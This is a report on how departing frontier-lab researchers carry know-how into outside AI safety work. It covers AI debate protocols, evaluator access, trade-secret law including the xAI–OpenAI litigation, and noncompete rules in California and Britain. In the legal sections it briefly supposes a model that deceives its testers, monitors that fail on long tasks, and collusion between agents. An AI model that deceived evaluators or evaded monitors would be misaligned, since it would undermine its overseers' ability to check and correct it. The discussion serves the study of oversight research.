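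Suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her. If even one of the 50 doesn't, she no longer has a majority, so Bob might have to check them all. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses. To avoid this, she has to find a sturdier argument or give up the claim.

Each subclaim may need its own argument, so the debate continues until it reaches a question a person can answer. If every step has a sensitivity of at most ρ (4 in the two-thirds example) and there are *d* steps, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With 99 subclaims at each of three steps, that is at least one in 64. About 290 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch the false claim 99 per cent of the time. A judge who checked every final question would need to make 970,299 judgements.

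The new protocol also improves on the 2025 one because its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgements on the same argument unless it uses some knowledge of how people make those judgements.

None of this needed an unreleased model or a large computing budget, which is probably why university researchers could contribute so much. They had a complete statement of the problem, and because the work was published openly, strangers found a mistake that the original team had missed. The university researchers also had co-authors at DeepMind, who provided at least some of the contact with a lab that a leaver might otherwise have supplied.

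The Austin work shows how easily someone could credit the wrong person. Scott Aaronson returned to the university from OpenAI in 2024, and two researchers there then published on AI debate and cited him. A study that counted citations near a leaver's new workplace would record this as a successful transfer of know-how. But the paper they cite is from 2008, seven years before OpenAI existed, and is about a general measure of how hard a computation is to check. Aaronson may have helped them in conversation, though the citation is no evidence that anything came from OpenAI.

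Professors who return from a lab have an advantage over METR and AISI because they train doctoral students, who may spend five years learning how one person works and then take those habits to other universities. These students would be a good place to look for evidence that leavers pass on research taste. Nobody seems to have studied whether the students of Aaronson, or of David Duvenaud in Toronto, choose different problems from comparable students in the same department.

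Debate remains an active research subject in late 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that debate wouldn't get credit for answers the judges already knew. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should pay more attention to whether training would teach a model to give the right answers, since a method of checking them isn't enough. Both papers start from the 2018 proposal, so Irving has clearly influenced outside research, but most of that influence comes from work he published while still at OpenAI.

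The influence on the labs is much less certain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production. A lab could be doing so privately, but for now debate is a research programme that leavers helped to spread and that remains unproven in practice.

### What reputation and contacts explain

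Barnes says that OpenAI contacted ARC about GPT-4 as part of its general red-teaming programme, in which outsiders look for dangerous behaviour before a model's release. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, wrote that his teams had started the programme (*Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*). ARC's early access to unreleased models therefore had little to do with technical secrets, and it depended on people who had stayed at OpenAI as well as on those who had left.

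Christiano told TIME that his good relations with people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made it "particularly easy" for ARC to evaluate their models. He also thought both companies would have wanted evaluations even without his involvement, because the case for evaluations was strong. That seems plausible, but they still had to choose an evaluator. Evaluators had hardly any track record, so it would have been natural for the companies to pick people they had worked with.

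Former lab researchers' contacts helped them get access, but the labs set the terms. Barnes said in 2024 that METR couldn't make a company do anything and needed permission to publish what it learned from private access. She said METR was not yet acting as an independent inspector.

Reputation explains even more in the case of Goodfire, a startup that builds tools for understanding and editing the inner workings of models. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023 and founded its mechanistic interpretability team. Much of his work there is public. MATS's *Thomas McGrath* lists a paper on the "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a language model partly make up for an earlier part that researchers have switched off. Outsiders, including Josh Engels's old university group, were also already working on interpretability.

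McGrath very likely took unwritten know-how with him, since anyone who builds up a research team learns which experiments tend to fail. But Goodfire's announcements emphasise credentials and give no example of a result that depended on that know-how. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* describes McGrath's role at DeepMind and two co-founders' background at a recruiting startup. *Announcing our $50M Series A* says the company's researchers wrote three of the most-cited papers in the field.

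Investors have to buy a researcher's knowledge without seeing it first, a problem Arrow described, but they can check the researcher's former employer and well-known papers. Their money pays for work that few universities could afford. In February 2026, Goodfire's staff wrote about recording the internal activity of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some of what looks like knowledge from DeepMind may instead be the result of having enough computers, paid for with money that DeepMind's name helped to raise.

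Irving left AISI in 2026, giving family reasons in *Reflections on AISI*, and then helped to start Resolution, a nonprofit that does theoretical and experimental work on alignment. According to Built In Charlotte's company profile, *Resolution*, its founders came from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, and it started with $160 million. Resolution says it should be able to attract world-class theorists because no other large alignment organisation concentrates on theory. It also cites its leaders' scientific reputation, including Irving's early work at OpenAI and DeepMind on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

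A researcher's reputation can also stay useful after their knowledge of their old employer is out of date. In September 2026, more than five years after Christiano left, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. His memory of the company's 2020 models can't be much use there. The foundation mentioned his early work on human feedback, his experience testing models for the US government, and his record as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. He had earned most of that reputation by publishing and working elsewhere.

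Brundage's experience shows that inside information can be useful for a limited time. He left OpenAI in October 2024 to work on AI policy, partly because the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him. He wrote that people at the labs had known for some time that a model performs better if it can use more computing power while answering, but that public analysis of the policy implications had only recently begun. Someone who left early in that period could have given outside researchers a useful head start. By the time Brundage announced his departure, the idea was public and most of that advantage was gone.

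He didn't expect his topics to change much either, since he had already published on all of them. He did expect changes in his angle and in how quickly he could share his findings. OpenAI also offered his new project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, without asking to review his work before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might make him less independent or make him appear so. OpenAI probably wouldn't have made the same offer to an unknown researcher with the same ideas.

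Funders could test how much of a leaver's success comes from their name by hiding applicants' names and former employers from half of the reviewers in a grant round and comparing the scores. If leavers did just as well with the reviewers who couldn't see this information, their ideas would probably explain their success. If their advantage disappeared, that would suggest the lab's name explained much of it. The comparison would be imperfect, since experts can often guess who wrote a proposal, and it would miss skills that show only once the research begins. But it would cost very little, and it would separate two explanations that can't be distinguished from the histories of METR, AISI and Goodfire.

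## What does trade-secret law let a leaver use?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab can use their own skills and anything the lab has published, but can't use or disclose the lab's trade secrets, even from memory. Much of the knowledge that makes them valuable to outside research is hard to classify as either skill or trade secret, and courts have settled very little about how to classify it for AI.

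The most important statutes are the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The federal act lets companies sue under chapter 90 of title 18 of the US Code, which had mainly dealt with crimes. The California act, which begins at section 3426 of the state's Civil Code, is the state's version of a model law that nearly every state has adopted.

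### What counts as a secret

Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret, even if no one has written it down. Under section 1839 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

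The federal definition of a trade secret used to depend on what "the public" knew. In 2016 Congress replaced "the public" with people who could get economic value from the information, so a fact that every large lab knows may not be a secret even if no university has heard of it. The change could let departing researchers use a fair amount of safety know-how, since labs that train similar models probably run into similar failures. But a researcher who has worked at only one lab usually can't tell which of its lessons other labs have also learned.

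California's definition, in section 3426.1, is much the same but doesn't exclude information that people could readily find out. A company there can therefore claim a secret that a competitor could have worked out easily, although the competitor can raise this in its defence.

xAI listed its security measures when it sued OpenAI in 2025. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, they included confidentiality agreements, limits on who could see the code, checks for unusual downloads, and a certificate in which departing staff confirm that they have returned or deleted everything. OpenAI (2025) responded in court that xAI had staff discuss work in messaging apps on their own phones and sometimes kept sending them information after they left. The law requires only reasonable measures, so a lab with ordinary security would probably meet the standard.

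xAI's list of secrets included "proprietary safety tuning protocols" alongside its source code, data-centre designs and research plans. A lab can therefore be expected to claim safety methods too, but it may find their economic value harder to show. Evidence that a model deceives its testers could badly embarrass the lab, but embarrassment isn't the test. The lab would have to show that someone else could profit from the information. It could probably do so for a technique that fixes the deception, and less easily for the bare fact that the deception happens. A confidentiality agreement might still forbid the researcher to reveal that fact.

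### Taking, using and disclosing

A company also has to prove misappropriation. Acquiring a secret counts as misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. Using or disclosing a secret without consent counts if the person learned it under a duty to protect it. Lab researchers nearly always have that duty, so using or disclosing a secret they learned through their ordinary work can be misappropriation even if they copied no files.

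A departing researcher's new employer is also liable if it uses or discloses a trade secret and has reason to know that the researcher had a duty to keep it secret. An outside group that recruits from frontier labs would struggle to claim it didn't know that lab staff sign confidentiality agreements.

Independent discovery is lawful, so a nonprofit that finds a failure through its own experiments can publish it even if a lab found the same failure first. If the nonprofit hires someone who already knew about the failure, it may have trouble showing that the discovery was its own. Dated notes from before the person arrived would be the best evidence.

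### Skill, memory and failed experiments

Employees own their general skill and experience. Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition (1995), an influential summary of American case law, an employer can't claim these as a trade secret even if it paid for the training that produced them. In *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), the law professor Camilla Hrdy points out that some of the knowledge employees may take would otherwise qualify as a trade secret, because it is valuable and unknown to competitors.

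Neither statute defines the boundary between an employee's skill and an employer's secret. The Restatement suggests asking whether the information is specific to one employer or common in the industry, how much the employee contributed to it, whether competitors have tried and failed to develop it, and whether the employee took documents. A researcher's sense of when a test result looks suspicious would count as skill on nearly all these questions, while the threshold at which one lab's monitor raises an alarm would probably count as a secret. But researchers often develop that sense by working for years with facts like the threshold, and can't separate the two when they leave.

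Information can still be a trade secret if a leaver carries it only in memory. The federal definition covers information "whether or how stored", and the Ohio Supreme Court applied Ohio's similar law to memorised information in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008). A pension analyst had left to run a competing business and contacted former clients without taking a list. The court held that memorising the client list didn't stop it from being a trade secret. Ohio decisions don't bind California courts, but the reasoning would apply equally to a list of test questions.

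The line is hardest to draw for negative know-how. Under the official commentary on the model law, a secret can have value "from a negative viewpoint". For example, if long and expensive research proves that a process won't work, a competitor who learns this could save the money the research would cost. In *Courtesy Temporary Service v. Camacho* (1990), a California appeal court applied the idea to a staffing agency's client list, partly because the work of compiling it had shown which businesses weren't interested.

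A person uses negative know-how by not doing something, which makes the rule awkward to apply. Suppose a researcher knows that a certain kind of monitor fails on long tasks, and their new colleagues propose building one. If the researcher can't use what they know, they apparently have to help build it or keep quiet while the group wastes four months. The trade-secret lawyer Charles Tait Graves criticised the rule for this reason in *The Law of Negative Knowledge* (2007), and also because people learn their trade largely through mistakes.

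A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team would run little legal risk by quietly avoiding failed workarounds that the team never named in print, because nobody could see them doing it. Telling a colleague "I wouldn't bet on that" is harder to classify. Describing each failed workaround, with the settings and results, would look much more like disclosing a trade secret. But it would also help outsiders most, because they could judge whether the method was hopeless or the team had made a mistake.

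### Why California rejects inevitable disclosure

A former employer might argue that departing researchers can't unlearn what they know and so are bound to use it in any similar job. In some states, a court can block the move on that basis, under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's plans for its drinks left for Quaker, the owner of Gatorade. A federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for several months. Employers have since used the doctrine successfully in other places that accept it, according to Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets*.

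California's courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), Schlage, a lock manufacturer, tried to stop a senior sales executive from working for one of its main competitors. He had signed only a confidentiality agreement, and the court declined to keep him from working, even though he had attended key meetings at Schlage after accepting the other job, according to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the doctrine would in effect turn such an agreement into a noncompete, which California doesn't allow. The employee would be under a restriction that they had never agreed to.

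*Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) limits what counts as using a trade secret. Silvaco made software for simulating electronic circuits and accused another company of building a rival product with its stolen source code. It then sued Intel, which had bought and run that product. The appeal court held that Intel hadn't used the secret because it never had the source code or knew what was in it. The court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe. Tishler cites the case for the broader rule that merely possessing a secret isn't misappropriation.

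Section 3426.2 of the Civil Code allows a court to block "threatened" misappropriation, so *Whyte* gives little protection to a researcher who announces a plan to publish a lab's secrets. Possessing the information can also be unlawful from the start if the person acquired it improperly. But California courts won't infer a threat simply because someone knows a lot and has taken a similar job. In an earlier case, quoted in FindLaw's *Trade Secret Developments in California*, a federal judge required "actual use or disclosure, or actual threat thereof".

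Under section 1836(b)(3)(A) of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal court can't stop someone from taking a new job. It can attach conditions to the job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". It also can't override state laws that protect people's freedom to work in their profession. These limits apply only to orders under the federal act, so an employer could still sue under the law of a state that accepts inevitable disclosure, the theory that someone's new job would inevitably lead them to use their former employer's secrets.

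### xAI sues OpenAI

The fullest test of these rules in AI began in the summer of 2025, when eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession. Seven joined OpenAI, and the eighth, the engineer Xuechen Li, accepted an offer there but never started. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired the eight as part of a scheme to obtain xAI's secrets.

xAI's most serious allegations were that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code to a personal device. Both had been messaging the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted app. xAI pointed to a link the recruiter sent Li the day before the alleged upload. OpenAI replied that the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder Li couldn't upload to. It also pointed out that xAI itself accused Fraiture of deleting the code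 while he still worked at xAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes Lin's main objection: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI told them to do it or that they used the material afterwards.

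The allegations about the other six people were weaker. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes two who had kept work chats on their own devices, and one who tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. Two more had only changed jobs. Lin also refused to hold OpenAI responsible as an employer for the alleged copying, because the engineers hadn't worked there at the time. Otherwise, a company could be liable whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from their last job, even if nobody opened them.

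xAI argued that it couldn't know what OpenAI had said to the engineers until it could demand OpenAI's records. Lin wasn't persuaded, and in March she also refused to pause the case for six months while xAI gathered evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she said xAI should have investigated before it sued.

xAI's difficulty is a real one. A company can often tell from outside that a competitor is using its customer list, because its customers start getting calls. It can't look at a language model and tell whose training code produced it. Beck Reed Riden suggest that companies look for suspiciously fast progress, as a court did in a 2019 case about self-driving cars. The defendant there had demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after a former employee's last day at the plaintiff, WeRide. In AI, however, every large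 lab makes rapid progress, so an unexpected improvement proves much less.

The second complaint focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports xAI's theory that OpenAI had fallen behind in training techniques that Li understood, and wanted him to reveal xAI's techniques. OpenAI had earlier denied that he gave such a presentation on the date xAI named.

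Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and didn't allow xAI to amend it again. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates to discuss their past work, and that asking doesn't imply that they want confidential information. A different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed a secret. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* summarises her view that the complaint at most described passively receiving information, which isn't misappropriation.

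An outside group therefore takes little legal risk in asking an applicant from a lab what they worked on. The applicant has less protection, because the ruling doesn't allow them to reveal trade secrets in their answer. In February, Lin had written that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees".

xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July, so the outcome isn't final. On the same day, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, alleging that xAI had sued in bad faith. xAI argued in its opening brief of 24 August that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar", as quoted in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit agrees, more companies could get far enough in a lawsuit to demand a competitor's internal records, and hiring from a lab would become riskier.

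In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI's chief hardware officer told Apple staff who were interviewing for jobs to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple can prove the allegation, it will have evidence of an instruction from OpenAI itself, which xAI's lawsuit lacked.

### The separate case against Xuechen Li

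xAI had already sued Li on 28 August 2025, almost a month before it sued OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a state law on computer data, and fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that he sold about $7 million in shares, quit three days later, and then admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing.

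In early September the court temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew the job offer. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order. Because of that concession, and because the order rested on alleged copying, it is a poor guide to how a court would treat a researcher who took only memories.

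The order also damaged xAI's other case. Since Li never worked at OpenAI, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that he had used its code there.

Li says the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him. He then invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. xAI's lawsuit against Li was still separate from the OpenAI case in June 2026, when Stempel reported Li's denial.

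### Seven things a researcher might bring

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a lab in California for a nonprofit that tests AI agents. They are good at designing tests that models don't recognise as tests, and they know a monitoring method that the lab has published. They remember that the lab spent four months on a monitor that failed on long tasks. They recall about 30 of the 400 questions in an internal test for deception, and they know how much computing power the lab spends on safety training. They still have an evaluation script on their laptop. They also believe that collusion between agents deserves more attention than jailbreaks.

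| What the researcher brings | Trade secret? | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at designing tests | No | Use it freely |
| Published method | No | Use it, without adding secret details |
| Failed experiment | Possibly | Unsettled |
| Internal test questions | Probably | Write new ones from scratch |
| Computing figures | Probably, while current | Use public estimates instead |
| Evaluation script | Very likely | Neither run it nor share it |
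| View of what matters | Usually not | Argue for it, without revealing the lab's plans |

The published method is safe to use only as far as the paper describes it. If the paper left out the settings that made the method work, the lab can still claim them as trade secrets. The nonprofit could find good settings through its own trials, but the researcher should probably not choose where those trials start.

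Writing out the 30 remembered questions again would count as using the test set, even with a few names changed. Writing new questions about deception would count as using the researcher's skill. Some questions will fall in between, such as one that catches a model with the same trick in a different story, and it isn't clear how a court would treat them. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* describes a March 2026 ruling in which a federal court accepted that AI datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own too general. A lab that wanted to protect one test set could describe it exactly.

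Competitors could use a lab's computing figures to estimate its costs or predict its next model. The nonprofit can quote an outside estimate, but the researcher can still give away the secret by confirming that estimate. Last year's figure may have lost most of its value, but the researcher can't easily know when it stopped being a secret.

The script is the most dangerous item. It might have reached the laptop innocently if the lab let staff work on their own machines, but keeping it would break a typical leaving agreement, and running it would count as use. Deliberately taking code can also be a crime, and each count of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty* reports a conviction over AI technology taken from Google, where prosecutors had charged seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. That case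 is much more serious than a forgotten script, but the nonprofit should still want the file gone before the researcher's first day. The researcher would do best to have a lawyer arrange this with the lab, since quietly deleting the file could look like destroying evidence.

The view about collusion belongs to the researcher, who could defend it with public incidents. Adding that the lab had moved 20 people onto the problem and dropped its work on jailbreaks would reveal research plans, which xAI included among the secrets it claimed. Beck Reed Riden also cites the law professors Hrdy and John Villasenor, who warn that companies tend to claim too much as secret in AI, so a lab's opinion of what is secret shouldn't settle the question.

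### When the new employer publishes its work

Neither statute exempts nonprofits or requires anyone to have made a profit. Disclosing a secret is enough for liability, and the secret's economic value can be its value to the lab's competitors, who would read the nonprofit's paper. A court could order the nonprofit to pay for the lab's losses even if the nonprofit gained nothing.

Publication can also end the secret. A lab can still keep a training method from others after a competitor quietly misuses it, but if a nonprofit posts the method online and it spreads, it becomes generally known and the lab can't make it secret again. The lab can still sue the people who published it. If it learns of a plan to publish in time, it has a strong reason to seek a court order before the paper appears.

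California's courts faced a similar problem in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. Andrew Bunner had posted a program for unlocking DVDs so that, he said, people could play them on Linux computers. In 2003 the state's supreme court held that free speech didn't automatically rule out an order against publishing trade secrets. It emphasised that these secrets were technical and didn't concern a public issue. In 2004 an appeal court lifted the order against Bunner because the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect.

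A finding that a popular AI model deceives its testers is much easier to defend as publicly important than a DVD code. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused on free-speech grounds to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, even though publication probably broke the state's trade-secret law. A safety nonprofit could make the same argument with a better cause. Its case would be stronger for publishing the finding than for publishing the test questions or code behind it. Even if a court allowed publication, the nonprofit could still have to pay damages. A separate immunity protects some confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials, but it doesn't cover publishing a paper.

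Publishing also makes misuse much easier to prove. xAI couldn't see inside OpenAI's models, but a lab can compare a nonprofit's paper with its own internal documents. If both describe the same odd threshold, the lab can make a plausible case without demanding the nonprofit's records.

Labs may still have less reason to sue a nonprofit than a competitor. A published safety finding would often lose them little revenue, the nonprofit would have little money to pay damages, and a lawsuit could draw attention to the finding. The nonprofit's lawyers would also ask for internal safety records, which the lab might have to hand over. A lab has more reason to sue if the paper helps competitors build stronger models.

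A lab can also respond without going to court. METR needs the labs' permission to study their unreleased models, and a lab can withdraw that permission far more easily than it can win a lawsuit. An outside group that depends on this access has good reason to be more careful about using what a new employee remembers from a lab than trade-secret law requires.

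## How far do noncompetes slow the transfer, and what does California's ban change?

A noncompete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Trade-secret law limits only what researchers can use in a new job. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, treats nearly all noncompetes as void. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, enforces them if they are reasonable. A safety researcher in San Francisco can therefore join a competitor within days of resigning, but one in London may have to wait up to a year.

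Noncompetes are probably a smaller obstacle to moves into outside research than that contrast suggests, because many nonprofits and universities don't compete with a lab. Garden leave delays every kind of move, because the old employer keeps paying a departing employee but doesn't let them work there or anywhere else.

### California's ban

Under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a contract is void to the extent that it restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872. It has exceptions for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, since the buyer of a business doesn't want the seller to compete with it. Ordinary employees aren't covered by these exceptions, but a researcher who sold a startup to a lab might be.

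Some federal courts used to read the section as allowing narrow restraints that left most of a person's profession open. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager at the accounting firm Andersen, and his contract barred him from doing similar work for his recent clients for 18 months after he left. When Andersen collapsed and sold part of its practice to HSBC, HSBC would hire him only if he gave up possible legal claims against Andersen in exchange for release from the noncompete. He refused and lost the offer. The court held that the noncompete was void even though it left him free to work for nearly everyone else. It didn't decide whether an employer could enforce a restraint needed to protect trade secrets.

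Employers kept using void noncompetes, and people who don't know the law may obey them. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers in 2014 and found noncompetes nearly as common in states that don't enforce them as in states that do (*Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*, 2021). A British government working paper, summarised in Wiggin's *Non-Compete Clauses*, notes that workers may comply with an unreasonable clause because they fear legal trouble.

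Two California laws that took effect on 1 January 2024 strengthened the state's ban on noncompetes. One wrote the *Edwards* ruling into section 16600 and made it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell affected staff, including people who had left since the start of 2022, that their noncompetes were void. The other added section 16600.5, which extends the ban to contracts signed anywhere, even if the person worked outside California at the time. Employees can sue an employer that tries to enforce such a term and recover damages and legal fees.

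California can't make courts elsewhere follow that section. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had a one-year noncompete under Massachusetts law. In February 2024 he left to run a competitor's office in Los Angeles and argued that California law should protect him. That September, in *DraftKings v. Hermalyn*, a federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order barring him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California.

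Some of DeepMind's London researchers have considered a similar move to California, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A California court would probably refuse to enforce an English noncompete against them. An English court might still issue an order against them, which would matter to anyone who owned property in Britain or hoped to move back.

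The ban gives researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of freedom to change employers. With a 12-month noncompete at OpenAI, John Schulman would still have been waiting to join Anthropic when he actually left it for a startup. But the ban doesn't let anyone take trade secrets, and labs can still make leaving expensive by issuing shares that staff earn over several years.

### The rest of the United States

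Most other states enforce noncompetes that a court considers reasonable in length and scope, but Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban nearly all of them. Since 2025, Florida has let employers hold some highly paid staff to noncompetes of up to four years. WBUR's *Fight over non-competes pits Mass. businesses against each other* (2026) reports that Massachusetts governor Maura Healey wants tighter limits and that local companies disagree about them.

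A court can restrict a researcher's work at a new employer without blocking the move, as an early dispute over an AI researcher shows. Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition expert and vice-president at Microsoft, left for Google in July 2005 despite a one-year noncompete. Microsoft sued in Washington State, and Google asked a court in California to declare the noncompete void. In September the Washington judge let Lee recruit staff for Google's new research centre in China but barred him from technical work on search and speech. The companies settled in December. A similar order would let a safety researcher join a new employer but bar them from the work where their know-how would be most useful.

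The United States has no national ban on noncompetes, although many articles from 2024 describe one. The Federal Trade Commission approved a rule in April 2024 that would have banned almost all noncompetes from 4 September. On 20 August, in *Ryan LLC v. FTC*, a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside nationwide, holding that the commission had no power to make it. The commission appealed but dropped the appeal in September 2025. Since the ruling, states have passed a series of limits on noncompetes for healthcare workers, according to Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails*.

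Members of Congress have revived efforts to limit noncompetes, but one of their two bills would do almost nothing for lab researchers. Ro Khanna introduced that bill on 22 October 2026, with Anna Paulina Luna as a cosponsor (EconoTimes, *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers*, 2026). It would protect people who earn less than $100,000 a year (McGreevy, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul*, 2026), and frontier labs pay researchers several times that. The other bill, the Workforce Mobility Act, would limit noncompetes more generally, with exceptions. Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (2026) announced its reintroduction on 1 September.

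### Google DeepMind's waiting periods

In April 2025, Business Insider reported that DeepMind was keeping some departing staff out of the industry for six months and some senior researchers for a year. According to TechRepublic's summary, the restrictions applied especially to people working on important projects such as Gemini. One former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes "selectively" to protect legitimate interests.

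The reports rely mainly on unnamed former employees and give no figure for how many people had to wait. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, said that every week someone there contacted him "in despair" about notice periods and noncompetes. By then he was leading AI work at Microsoft, which competes with Google for staff, so he had an interest in making the terms look bad. But Google didn't deny using them.

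Noncompetes and garden leave are different restrictions, though the press often treats them as the same. A researcher on garden leave is still an employee, with pay and all the usual duties, and may not take any other job. A noncompete begins when employment ends, is usually unpaid, and covers only competitors. English contracts often subtract time on garden leave from the noncompete. A researcher who wants to join a nonprofit needs to know how much of a year's wait is garden leave, because garden leave rules out nonprofit jobs too.

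English courts presume that a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary, as Macfarlanes' *Shorter, smarter or scrapped* explains. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) cites a British government estimate that about 5 million employees have noncompetes, typically lasting about six months. Some hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*.

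### Britain's promise to legislate

British governments have been considering noncompete reform for a decade. Ministers called for evidence in 2016 and concluded that restraints on former staff were "a valuable and necessary tool", according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. In 2023 a later government promised to cap noncompetes at three months but never did. The government's working paper of November 2025 lists the cap again as an option, along with others that include a complete ban and a ban for workers earning below a certain salary.

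In September 2026, Inherent Labs, an AI startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that 20 founders signed it. British startups and investors complain that California's ban on noncompetes puts them at a disadvantage.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised in Manchester on 9 October that the government would legislate so that noncompetes no longer stop promising startups and growing companies from hiring the people they want (*PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit*, 2026). Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026) quotes him comparing the plan to the Bosman ruling, the 1995 European judgment that let footballers change clubs freely when their contracts ended. He gave no details of the law, as Crane's *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026)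 noted the same day.

Banks, hedge funds and consultancies objected within days. TheCityUK, which represents large financial companies, warned against a single rule for every industry. Other groups said that noncompetes protect intellectual property, client relationships and the money companies spend on developing staff. The law firm Lewis Silkin had argued in *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) that some businesses invest in Britain only because they can enforce such protections. A frontier lab could make the same argument about its London office. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, supports reform because it thinks people moving between jobs helps the economy grow.

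Employment lawyers have warned that if Parliament bans or shortens noncompetes, employers can lengthen notice periods and put people on garden leave instead. City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour’s non-compete shake-up* quotes one lawyer as saying that companies may have to pay for six or 12 months of leave to keep someone from a competitor. That would deter many employers, but Google could easily afford it. Researchers would be better off than under an unpaid noncompete, but nonprofits hoping to hire them could be worse off. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will also look at long notice periods, according to InternetUA.

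A law that followed Burnham's wording and helped only startups and growing companies might also leave out moves to a nonprofit, a university or a government institute. That would matter only if noncompetes apply to such moves.

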